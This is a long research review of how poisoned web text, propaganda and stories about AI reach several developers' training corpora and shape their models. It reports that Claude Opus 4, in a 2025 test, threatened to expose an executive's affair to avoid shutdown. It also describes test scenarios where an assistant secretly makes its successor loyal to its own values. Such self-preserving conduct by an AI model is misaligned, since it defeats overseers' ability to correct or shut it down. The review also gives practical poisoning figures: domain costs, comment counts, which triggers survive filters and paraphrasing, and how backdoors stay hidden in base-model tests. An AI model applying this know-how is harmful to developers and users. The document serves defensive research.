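In the last calculation, each developer's model had a fixed chance of being affected by poison in a shared source. That chance depends partly on the inclusion probability, which is the probability that the poisoned text gets into the developer's finished corpus. One campaign threatens several developers only if the inclusion probability is high enough for each of them.

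### Attacks on known datasets

An attacker who knows what data developers will download can target that data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues described two ways to do this in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023).

Makers of large image datasets often publish only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, and anyone who buys such a domain can choose what later users download from it. Carlini and colleagues examined ten datasets and found that all were exposed in this way. For $60, they could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M. They bought a few domains for each dataset, served no images from them, and over six months logged more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

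The second concerns Wikipedia. Editors often revert vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots, and a snapshot keeps whatever an article said when it was copied. Carlini and colleagues found that an outsider could predict fairly well when an article would be copied. They estimated that well-timed edits could have entered the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles, and for a median of 8.2% across other languages. These estimates use conservative assumptions about timing but leave out rate limits and bans, which would probably stop anyone from editing on that scale.

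Both attacks would reach multiple developers at once, because everyone who downloads a poisoned snapshot gets the same poisoned articles. The number of corpora affected therefore depends mainly on how many developers use that snapshot.

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used the expired-domain attack and found none. In the two datasets they checked, only one domain fitted the pattern, and it belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

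The maintainers of six datasets have since added a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code that no longer matches if the image changes. Carlini and colleagues also added a hash check to the most popular download tool. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched the originals, so a user who requires a match loses most of the harmless images too. Three datasets published after the warning had no hashes.

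It is less clear what has changed at Wikipedia. Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order, or holding back a snapshot until editors had reviewed recent changes. In January 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation adopted a new export system and cut its public snapshots to one a month. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026) describes the new files as more stable but does not mention poisoning, so the change is not evidence of a fix.

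Neither kind of defence works for Common Crawl. Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody has a trusted original of the web to compare the crawl with, and that no editor reviews changes to web pages.

### Comments on ordinary web pages

Graf and colleagues studied a route that doesn't depend on any particular dataset. Many pages include text from people other than their owners, such as readers' comments, and a crawler saves this along with everything else. Someone who posts widely cannot know which comments will end up in a corpus, but can expect some fraction to get there. Their method, HalfLife, estimates this fraction by multiplying three probabilities:

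P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment is extracted) × P(page passes the filters)

P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

To estimate the first probability, they scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. To estimate the second, they replaced real comments in saved copies of such pages with their own questions and answers, which averaged 37.5 words. The planted text survived extraction 71.9% of the time.

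The third probability comes from the pipeline behind Dolma 3. Of the pages that reached it, 28.8% passed the simple rules, 40.4% of those passed the language filters, and 47.1% of the pages that remained passed the quality filter, so 5.5% passed overall. Deduplication made no difference. Multiplying this 5.5% by the first two probabilities gives about 0.13%, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%.

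The planted text had little effect on whether a page passed the filters. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time. Graf and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds using feedback from the pipeline, but the pass rate did not significantly improve. This is probably because the filters score whole pages, so a short comment is kept or dropped along with the article above it. A quality filter therefore offers little protection against a planted comment on a high-quality page.

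Graf and colleagues set the attacker's target at 250 poisoned documents because another team had found that number sufficient to plant a backdoor. With a 0.13% chance of inclusion, averaged over all pages, the attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. Many of those pages have no comment section. On pages that do, the estimated chance of inclusion is about 4%, so roughly 6,300 comments would be enough.

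That assumes the comments stay up, which is where I would expect the estimate to be too high.

The product leaves out spam filters, moderators, and the chance that a crawler last visited the page before the comment appeared. Because posting on real websites could have harmed people, Graf and colleagues tested it only on their own copies of the blogging software WordPress, with its default settings. In their survey of comment systems, only about 84,000 of 373,000 pages with comments let people post without an account. Counting only those pages lowers the inclusion probability from 0.13% to 0.03%.

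They also note that 0.13% of documents is more than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3. But to reach that share, an attacker would have to comment on every page that accepts comments. That would be about 73 million pages in a crawl the size of October 2026's, which Common Crawl puts at 2.16 billion pages. So 0.13% is an upper limit for this route, and a real campaign would fall far short of it.

Advertisements hardly reach training data, although they look like an even easier way in because anyone can pay an advertising network to place material on other people's pages. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty, because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl's crawler does not run them.

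A crawler that runs scripts would get much the same result. When Graf and colleagues loaded 10,000 of the pages in a browser, most of the ad slots filled, but usually with a sealed frame whose contents do not become part of the page's text. None of the text they could extract came from an advertiser.

Some developers rewrite pages with a language model before training, which removes some kinds of poison much better than others. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase poisoned pages that had passed every filter. Claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65% of documents. A trigger phrase meant to unlock harmful answers survived in only 7%, and strings of random characters in about 1%. A developer that rewrites its web text may remove most artificial triggers but keep most of the slanted opinions. A trigger made of ordinary words might survive more often than the one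 tested.

### The same text under different filters

Graf and colleagues tested one pipeline, but how many developers a campaign reaches depends on how much their pipelines differ. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared several pipelines, using material that opponents of AI already serve to crawlers. One source was Poison Fountain, a service that generates text and code with deliberate errors for website owners to pass to AI crawlers. Another was Nepenthes, which traps crawlers in an endless maze of pages filled with plausible nonsense.

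Zhang and colleagues reproduced the pipelines behind three public text corpora and measured how much of each kind of text survived:

| Text | C4 | FineWeb | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 50.8% | 13.0% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes pages (built from web text) | 3.6% | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 15.3% | 8.7% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 55.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

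Poison Fountain text was about 500 times as likely to survive the C4 pipeline as the DCLM pipeline, although the DCLM figure is based on a single surviving document out of 968. C4 is an old corpus, and current developers may filter more like FineWeb or DCLM. But even those two pipelines' survival rates for ordinary crawled pages differ by a factor of about 40.

C4 kept the most Poison Fountain text, while FineWeb kept the most Nepenthes text. DCLM stopped nearly all of the Poison Fountain text but let through 2% of the Nepenthes pages, ten times its rate for ordinary pages. An attacker who tests text against one public pipeline therefore learns only a little about whether another will keep it.

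These differences depend little on whether the text is true. Zhang and colleagues checked a sample of Poison Fountain's output by hand and found errors in 68% of it. The pipelines rejected its text mainly because it looked like technical documentation, and FineWeb removed real documentation at an even higher rate. DCLM's quality classifier, on its own, accepted 42.6% of the Poison Fountain text but only 11.2% of real English pages from the crawl.

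Zhang and colleagues also ran examples from three published poisoning attacks through the filters. The poisoned versions passed at rates within 6.4 percentage points of the rates for the clean versions.

Code got through more easily. The pipeline for StarCoder2, an open collection of code and models, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of real code from GitHub. The pipeline takes code from public repositories instead of web crawls, so someone would first have to upload the poisoned code to such a repository.

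All of these pipelines are public. Outsiders can't run the same test on the largest developers' pipelines, and the results give little idea of where those pipelines would fall between C4 and DCLM.

### What has already got in

Some of the anti-AI material has reached Common Crawl. In the crawls from January to June 2026, Zhang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents from three sites that people had disclosed on Reddit. Only 14 of the documents came from Poison Fountain. The makers of the tools ran all three sites, and the one independent Poison Fountain site that the researchers checked did not appear in the archive.

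Zhang and colleagues also found one Nepenthes page in the released FineWeb corpus. They searched the parts of FineWeb made from two crawls, and those crawls contained 36 archived Nepenthes pages. Their copy of the pipeline kept about 3% of such pages, so about one of the 36 should have remained. A single page is very little evidence, but it suggests that tests on reproduced pipelines are a reasonable guide to what ends up in a real corpus.

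Propaganda has entered the archive in much larger amounts. The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has used AI tools to publish millions of articles. *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found that Common Crawl contained about 40,000 pages from the network's English-language site by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. DFRLab considers the network almost certainly intended to influence language models.

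This proves that Common Crawl archived the pages, but not that any developer trained on them. To look for evidence of training, DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta, the opening of a known article and checked whether the model produced the rest. The test was inconclusive for the Pravda network because the model's training data end in December 2023 and most Pravda articles are newer.

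It did work for a January 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT, which made false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year. The model reproduced it almost word for word, which is hard to explain unless the article was in the training data. It may not have come from Common Crawl, though, since Meta has its own crawlers and other websites may have copied the text.

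DFRLab ran the same test on Doppelgänger, another Russian influence operation. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of the site's text. DFRLab takes this as a sign that archived text does not always reach training. That is true in general, since filters remove most archived pages, but the test is weak evidence that Meta removed these pages. Models are much more likely to memorise text that they see many times, and a page can influence a model that cannot reproduce it.

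Common Crawl saved many pages from a third operation, the pro-China network Glassbridge, without their text, because the pages use scripts to load it. Press releases on the network's sites did not need scripts, and the model could reproduce one of them almost word for word.

Some evidence also suggests that such material survives filtering. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched Nemotron, a filtered dataset from NVIDIA, for documents from 306 domains linked to the Pravda network. The high-quality part contained 21,998 of them, or 30 per million documents, compared with 2 per million in the low-quality part. This may be because text written like news scores well for quality.

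These counts may include legitimate journalism. Brandizzi's earlier search of Common Crawl with the same list found documents from as far back as 2013, mostly in Ukrainian and Slovak. Pravda means "truth" and is also part of the names of ordinary newspapers in Ukraine and Slovakia. Brandizzi classed only about 2.68% of the Common Crawl documents as hardcore propaganda. The high-quality part of Nemotron would contain about 590 such documents if the same share applied there.

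The clearest case involving two developers was an accident. "Vegetative electron microscopy" is a meaningless phrase that has appeared in scientific papers. Researchers at ADM+S, an Australian research centre, asked models to complete passages from the original papers. GPT-3 consistently supplied the phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5.

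Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real — it’s not* reports that the researchers think the phrase probably entered GPT-3 through Common Crawl. That could also explain why Claude produced it, though Anthropic might instead have picked it up from later papers that repeated the mistake. Either way, an obscure error entered two rival companies' models without anyone trying to put it there.

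### From one corpus to several

Nobody has measured how much of a single campaign reaches several commercial corpora. Suppose, purely for illustration, that developer A has the inclusion probability that Graf and colleagues estimated, developer B's filters are ten times stricter, and developer C removes all comments before training.

| Pages the attacker tries | Poisoned documents at A (0.13%) | At B (0.013%) | At C (comments removed) |
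|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 260 | 26 | 0 |
| 2,000,000 | 2,600 | 260 | 0 |

If the attacker needs about 250 documents in each corpus, the smaller campaign succeeds only at A. The larger one also succeeds at B, and leaves A with ten times as many poisoned documents as the attacker needs. A campaign large enough to get past B's filters is also large enough for every developer with more lenient filters, so the attacker doesn't need to produce any more documents to reach them.

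One campaign can poison both A and B even if they have no poisoned pages in common. Even in the smaller campaign, B should receive 26 poisoned documents. If pages passed its filters independently, the chance of B receiving none would be about one in 200 billion. The real chance is higher because pages from the same site tend to pass or fail together, but a campaign spread over thousands of sites would still be very likely to get at least one page into each corpus. Low overlap with a rival's corpus is therefore poor protection against a large campaign.

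Developer C, by contrast, removes comments entirely, so posting more of them would not help the attacker there. Graf and colleagues suggest this defence, along with comparing successive crawls of a page to flag newly added comments. Removing comments would not protect C from an attacker who runs websites, as the Pravda network does.

The results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gap between developers could be much larger than a factor of ten. At their survival rates, an attacker would need about 250,000 archived documents like Poison Fountain's to leave 250 in a corpus filtered like DCLM. The same campaign would leave about 32,500 in one filtered like FineWeb. Poison Fountain is far smaller, with 14 archived documents in six months.

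If the Pravda network's 40,000 archived English pages survived filtering at the same rates as ordinary crawled pages, about 3,500 would remain after FineWeb's filters and about 80 after DCLM's. Fluent English articles might survive at higher rates, because many of the ordinary pages were removed for not being in English. But a few thousand articles on subjects that many other pages also cover may change a model much less than 250 documents built around a unique trigger.

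A larger campaign is also easier to notice. Researchers already keep a list of the Pravda network's domains, and a developer can block them all before training. No such list exists for comments scattered over thousands of unrelated websites, and blocking those websites would also remove their articles from the training data.

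## Whether the same poison produces the same behaviour in different models

Poison in several developers' corpora can cause their models to fail together only if it changes each finished model in much the same way. The models differ in size, design, post-training and the amount of clean text that dilutes the poison. Any of these could make a backdoor work in one model and fail in another. Researchers have mostly studied these differences one at a time, in models much smaller than commercial ones.

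### How much poison a model needs

Earlier experiments measured poison as a percentage of the training data. If that percentage determines whether poisoning works, a larger training set protects a model. An attacker would need 20 times as many poisoned documents to affect a model trained on 20 times as much text, so a campaign with only enough documents to poison a small developer's model would fail against a large developer's.

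Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using a fixed amount of computing well. Each corpus included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

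They measured the result with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant visibly damaged text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. The largest model was no harder to poison than the smallest, even though it had about 22 times as much clean text and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens, compared with 0.0035% of the smallest model's. Halving or doubling the usual amount of training text for the two smaller sizes also made little difference.

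If poisoning a model takes nearly the same number of documents regardless of its size, an attacker can use one campaign against models of every size without knowing how large any of them are. Relying on several developers would then give less protection against poisoning. A developer with a larger corpus may even be easier to poison, because it collects more of the web and therefore more of the planted pages.

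Stricter filters can still protect a developer from a small campaign. In the earlier example, the smaller campaign left 26 poisoned documents at developer B, well below the 100 that failed here.

The figure of 250 documents may not apply to comments, though. The poisoned documents Souly and colleagues used averaged 1,680 tokens, while the comments Graf and colleagues planted averaged roughly 50. If the amount of poisoned text matters as well as the number of documents, an attacker would need many more than 250 comments.

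Souly and colleagues found the same pattern for a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, and again when they poisoned the data used for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. In both models, the attack's success depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on the amount of clean data. With Llama, this held even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The two companies' models responded to the same kind of poison in much the same way, though the attacker had to get it into the fine-tuning data.

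Applying the pretraining result to commercial models requires a large extrapolation. The largest corpus in the experiment had 260 billion tokens, and developers now train on trillions. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had spread the poison through the earlier training. Gibberish is also about the simplest behaviour anyone could plant, and the researchers did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives post-training.

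A harder behaviour seems to need far more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch and turned them into agents that run commands on a user's computer. Their backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker. They gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted the attack as successful if any attempt produced the malicious command.

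With a rare string as the trigger and about 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the training tokens, the backdoor worked in the largest agent on 10.5% of prompts on average. With 2,500 documents, ten times the number that reliably produces gibberish, it worked on only 1.4%. An attacker who posted comments would need about 12.6 million of them to get 500,000 into a corpus filtered like Dolma 3, compared with about 6,300 to get 250 in. Posting 12.6 million comments would be hard to hide.

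Chance also played a large part in the results. The 10.5% is an average over three training runs that differed only in their random starting conditions, and one run reached 20.0%. If results vary that much with the same training setup, two developers with different setups could easily get different results from the same poison. All three sizes of model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the experiment cannot show whether this backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data.

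### What post-training removes

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good example answers, and continues with training on which of two answers people prefer. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether pretraining poison survives both steps. They trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poison, and planted four behaviours in separate models.

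Three of the four attacks survived. The first made some models respond to every prompt with gibberish after the trigger, and it persisted even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. The second made a model repeat its prompt, which could reveal private instructions. In models with more than a billion parameters, this backdoor extracted more of the prompt than a hand-written attack did on clean models. The third used no trigger and planted a belief, such as a preference for one brand of printer or the false claim that California is larger than Texas. Models kept a consistent bias towards the planted answers.

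The fourth backdoor was meant to make models comply with harmful requests, but after post-training the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones. The poison still had an effect, because the trigger often made their answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn the behaviour properly, so a more capable model might keep it.

Graf and colleagues got a less worrying result for planted beliefs. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, poison raised the preference for the chosen brand by 19.0 percentage points after pretraining. Instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, cut the increase to 2.6 points. The test used only 20 held-out pairs of statements for each pair of brands, so some of that remainder may be noise. No increase remained after tuning when the planted text had no labels marking it as a question and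 answer.

Reducing the amount of poison a hundredfold, to 0.001% of tokens, made surprisingly little difference to the final effect. In the same model, the effect at this level was 11.2 points before instruction tuning and 2.3 points after it. The final effect seems to have depended more on post-training than on the amount of poison.

Backdoors may survive post-training better than beliefs because training mainly changes how a model responds to inputs that resemble the training examples. Post-training includes thousands of ordinary questions, so it could change how a model answers a question about cars even if none of the examples mention Citroën. It would not normally include the attacker's trigger, so it would not train the model to stop giving the planted response. The failed attempt to make models comply with harmful requests fits this explanation, because safety training covers harmful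 requests directly.

That doesn't explain why planted beliefs lasted in one experiment and mostly disappeared in the other. The two teams used different corpora, model sizes and post-training data, and neither tried the other's post-training on its own poisoned models. If the post-training data made the difference, the same planted preference could survive in one developer's model and disappear from another's.

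Hu and colleagues' results further complicate the contrast between backdoors and beliefs. They wrote their poison in two forms: example conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the malicious command, and ordinary prose stating as fact that the trigger calls for that command. When the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, the prose succeeded on 92.7% of prompts in the largest agent, while the example conversations succeeded on only 3.2%.

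Their explanation is that clean post-training can overwrite a response habit, but it teaches the agent to use tools without correcting the false fact. A planted belief may therefore persist strongly if post-training doesn't cover the situation it concerns. Brand preferences are more likely to be overwritten, because post-training includes many questions where they show up.

| Behaviour planted in pretraining | Model size (parameters) | After post-training |
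|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 0.6 to 7 billion | Up to 100% of prompts |
| Compliance with harmful requests after a trigger | 0.6 to 7 billion | No measurable effect |
| Preference for a brand | 1.3 billion | +2.6 points, down from +19.0 |
| Malicious command, stated as a fact | 4 billion | 92.7% of prompts with a file path, 10.5% with a rare string |
| Malicious command, shown in example conversations | 4 billion | 3.2% with a file path, 0.0% with a rare string |

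Post-training can also make a backdoor more effective. Just after pretraining, the agents rarely produced the malicious command, because the models had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. Clean fine-tuning taught them that format, and the success rate with the file-path trigger rose to 92.0% and stayed almost unchanged through two further stages of training. A developer would have seen little sign of the backdoor by testing only the base model, or by testing the finished agent without the trigger. Poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks and produced the command in at most 0.06% of responses to prompts without the trigger.

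Every developer has its own format for marking who is speaking in a conversation. Zhang and colleagues kept the real format out of the poison, as did Hu and colleagues, and the backdoors still worked. In these experiments, the differences in format were therefore no obstacle for an attacker who wants to reach several developers' models.

The two newer studies found opposite effects of model size. In the brand experiment, instruction tuning left about 40% of the effect in the smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest. In the agent experiment, success with the file-path trigger rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. Perhaps larger models are better both at learning from post-training and at retaining rare associations that post-training doesn't target. If so, the most capable models from different developers are more likely to share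 a backdoor than a planted opinion, but results from models with at most four billion parameters are a weak basis for predictions about them.

### Poison that crosses between model families

A model family is a series of related models from one developer, such as Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Some hidden signals in training data affect only models closely related to the one that produced them. In a 2025 experiment, Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to be obsessed with a particular animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers sometimes came to favour the same animal, although the data never mentioned it. This effect is called subliminal learning.

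According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues reliably found subliminal learning in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The title attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added parameters. The effect almost vanished when a Qwen model was trained on data from GPT-4o. That would reassure anyone who uses models from several developers, since a signal that works only between models with the same starting parameters should not spread from one company's models to another's.

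Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found a variant that does spread. They had a teacher write short answers to everyday instructions while favouring a particular target, such as Ronald Reagan or Catholicism. They then removed every answer that openly referred to the target or, in the judgement of another model, showed any fondness for it. Models that trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference. In the main experiments, answers written by Google's Gemma 3 changed GPT-4.1 as well as other models, and three further models gave these results:

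| Model trained on Gemma 3's answers | Named Reagan as favourite | Named Catholicism as favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B (Google) | 6% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3 14B (Alibaba) | 96% | 12% |

The same models never named either target after training on clean answers. Gemma 4 is related to the teacher but had the weakest response to the Reagan data, so being related to the teacher did not predict the result. No model was generally more vulnerable than the others. Qwen3 was the most affected by one dataset and the least affected by the other, so a buyer could not have known in advance which developer's model would be resistant.

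The test had 50 questions, so Llama and Qwen3 must both have named Reagan on at least 35 of them. Comparing only those two models would usually have shown agreement. Gemma 4 named Reagan on just three questions, so adding it would have exposed the preference almost every time.

This experiment provides little direct evidence about poison on the web. The poison was in fine-tuning data, and in the main tests all of that data came from the biased teacher. The effect also depended on the poisoned share of the dataset. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000, whereas Souly and colleagues found that backdoors need a near-constant number of poisoned examples. Planted web pages are a tiny share of any pretraining corpus. To affect several developers this way, an attacker would need a fine-tuning dataset that they all use, or a model whose answers they all train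 on.

Shared web text might still play a part. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn similar associations in pretraining between subtle features of wording and particular people or ideas, which would let a signal in one model's text affect another model. They have not identified those features. If they are right, shared text could make models from different developers susceptible to the same poison, even if it is introduced much later. Having another model paraphrase every answer didn't remove the signal. GPT-4.1 still named Reagan 60% of the time, compared with 80% when the researchers had only removed a random tenth of the data.

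An attacker can also tailor poison to one model and hope that it works on others. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on different sets of poisoned examples, keeping the number of poisoned examples and everything else fixed. The backdoor's success rate ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples they used. They searched for the strongest sets for that model, then tried them on nine others, five of them Llama models and the rest from the Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families.

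The advantage carried over only weakly. For a backdoor that made models refuse harmless requests, the best tailored set beat the best random set in six of the nine models. It did so in four for one that produced a destructive command, and in six for one that made models agree to harmful requests. That is 16 wins in 27 comparisons, where chance would give 13 or 14. Outside the Llama family it was seven in 12. Some of the wins were also tiny, such as a loss of 0.590 against 0.591 in one Gemma model. (The loss measures how unlikely a model finds the planted response, so a lower figure is better for the attacker.)

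This comparison measures how much tailoring helps, not whether the poison works in other families. A random set can work well without tailoring. In the Mistral model, the best random set for the destructive command had a loss of only 0.006, meaning the model gave each token of the planted response a probability of about 99%. In Llama 2 7B, the best random set for the refusal backdoor had a loss of 1.989, or a probability of about 14% per token. Llama 2 comes from the same developer as the model that the attacker tailored the sets to, so a shared developer did not guarantee success here.

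How a developer trains can matter as much as which model it starts from. When Muhamed and colleagues doubled the clean data, their backdoors stopped working altogether if training updated the model only after each full pass through the dataset. With the more usual updates after each small batch, the same data produced success rates of up to 71% in individual runs. A poisoned dataset that looks harmless in one developer's tests could therefore be dangerous for another.

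### Inheriting poison from another model

Distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher, could spread poison between developers. A developer whose own corpus is clean could pick it up by training on text that another company's model wrote.

Ordinary backdoors mostly don't survive distillation. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, distilled six backdoored versions of Llama 2 into clean copies, using a popular set of harmless instructions. The triggers worked on between 10% and 93% of harmful requests in the teachers, but on less than 6% in every student. The strongest teacher's backdoor fell from 93.3% to 2.0%. Attackers choose rare triggers to avoid detection, so the triggers rarely appear in the text used for distillation, and the student is trained on almost no examples of the teacher's response to them.

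An attacker who plans for distillation can pass on a backdoor much more reliably. Backdoors that De Muri and colleagues designed for this purpose worked up to about 60% of the time in the student models. They often transferred even when the attacker guessed wrong about which instructions the student's developer would use. But in the main experiment, the teacher and student were both Llama models with the same vocabulary, and the student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token. A rival company that collects only another model's finished answers gets much less information.

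Accidental faults can also pass from one model to another. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned teachers to give harmful advice in a narrow area, then used them to train students on harmless prompts. The students then gave some unsafe or untruthful answers. The effect was stronger when the students wrote all the text themselves and the teacher only scored it than when the students copied the teacher's answers. In that setup, checking the text for harmful content would not have been enough, because the problem came from the teacher's scores.

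Each student in that experiment started from the same model as its teacher, so the result applies best within one company, where a developer may use one version of a model to train another. Of the teacher-student experiments, only *Phantom Transfer* gives strong evidence that a disposition can pass between rival model families through text alone, and its teacher had instructions to favour the target in every answer. A commercial model with a rare backdoor would show far weaker signs of it in the text it writes for others.

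### Following one crawl through several developers

None of these papers tested one poisoned crawl in several developers' full pipelines. The pretraining experiments added poison to corpora that had already been filtered, and each study that included post-training used a single recipe for it. In separate studies, though, two teams trained different models on different data, and triggers that produce gibberish worked for both. This suggests that the simplest backdoors don't depend on the details of one pipeline.

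Separate success rates are not enough to calculate how often a poison would affect two developers' models together, because the results may not be independent. Measuring this overlap would require an experiment that exposes each developer's model to the same poison.

Such a test would start with a crawl containing a known number of harmless planted documents. Each developer would run the crawl through its own text extraction, filters and data mixture, count the planted documents that remained, and then pretrain and post-train a model in its usual way. Testers would try the same triggers on all the finished models and record which models failed on the same ones. They would also need clean models for comparison, and repeated runs because the results for agents varied so much by chance.

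Academic researchers could do a small version now. Two public curation pipelines and two public post-training recipes would give four combinations. One round would need only two pretraining runs, because each poisoned base model could go through both recipes. The largest model that Graf and colleagues trained took about nine hours on four groups of H100 chips, so a well-funded laboratory could do even a dozen such runs. The models would still be far smaller than commercial ones.

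Zhang and colleagues have proposed that developers of commercial models plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs and check which ones survive. If several developers planted the same backdoors in a crawl they all use, each could publish its results without revealing its data or filters. They would have to keep the triggers secret from the staff who run the filters, because those staff could otherwise remove the planted pages by hand and the test would no longer resemble a real attack.

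## Whether common web text gives models the same unwanted tendencies

Models could acquire unwanted dispositions without an attacker, because every large web corpus already contains stories about rebellious machines. It is not yet known whether models learn how to behave from such writing.

The best evidence is an experiment on small models in which researchers changed only the text about AI. Outsiders cannot run this experiment on a commercial developer's corpus, so they rely on Anthropic's attempt to explain its own model's failures and on tests that compare finished models.

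### An experiment that changed only the text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compares four 6.9-billion-parameter base models trained from scratch. The first was trained on 500 billion tokens of ordinary web text from DCLM, then on 50 billion tokens of longer and better material. For the second, a blocklist removed documents about AI and unfavourable mentions of intelligent non-human characters such as HAL 9000. This removed 9.3% of the web text, which was replaced by repeating other documents. The other two models were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of their training tokens. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's synthetic documents and well in the other's.

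The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios in which an AI assistant must choose between two actions. The misaligned action would help the assistant avoid shutdown, gain resources or protect its own aims. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' specification or, secretly, to the assistant's own values. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the scenarios. Another 1,503 scenarios tested whether any effect extended to situations the documents didn't cover.

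| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus misaligned examples | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus aligned examples | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary writing about AI raised the rate of misaligned choices by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other. Every developer's corpus contains plenty of such writing, so this is direct evidence that shared text can push models in the same direction.

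On average, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action slightly less than half the time. Random choice would give half, so this result is not evidence that ordinary text makes a model prefer misbehaviour. The filtered model's low rate is harder to explain, because its training data contained very little about how an AI might behave. Perhaps the model defaulted to what people's writing treats as decent conduct, and text about AI weakens that default, but the experiment cannot establish this.

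Adding bad examples raised the rate by six points on the questions they matched and had no effect on the others, while adding good examples cut it by more than 30 points on both. The bad examples may have had less effect because the web already describes so many misbehaving machines that a few more make little difference. A developer can apparently reverse the effect of common text by adding a small amount of its own, which will make its model differ from those of rivals that don't.

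All four models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. With standing instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained on good examples. Because the post-training was the same, this 25-point gap came from pretraining.

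Contrary to the pattern, the model with extra bad examples made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model after post-training, with or without the standing instructions. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. When they instead added the bad examples near the end of base training, some of the increase in misaligned choices lasted. So a corpus with more stories about rebellious machines will not necessarily produce a worse finished model, and two developers who train on the same stories at different stages could get different results.

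The cost of pretraining limited the experiment to one run per condition. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference of 36 points but could explain one of six. The models also picked answers in the test rather than taking actions, and the post-training left out the reinforcement learning that large developers now use heavily. Its safety data mostly covered harmful requests from users and included little about AIs that seek power or deceive their developers. Post-training aimed at those problems might have removed more of the difference.

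### Why Claude blackmailed in tests

Anthropic found a similar gap in its own post-training. In a 2025 test, Claude Opus 4 managed the email of a fictional company and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. It threatened to expose the affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates where this behaviour came from.

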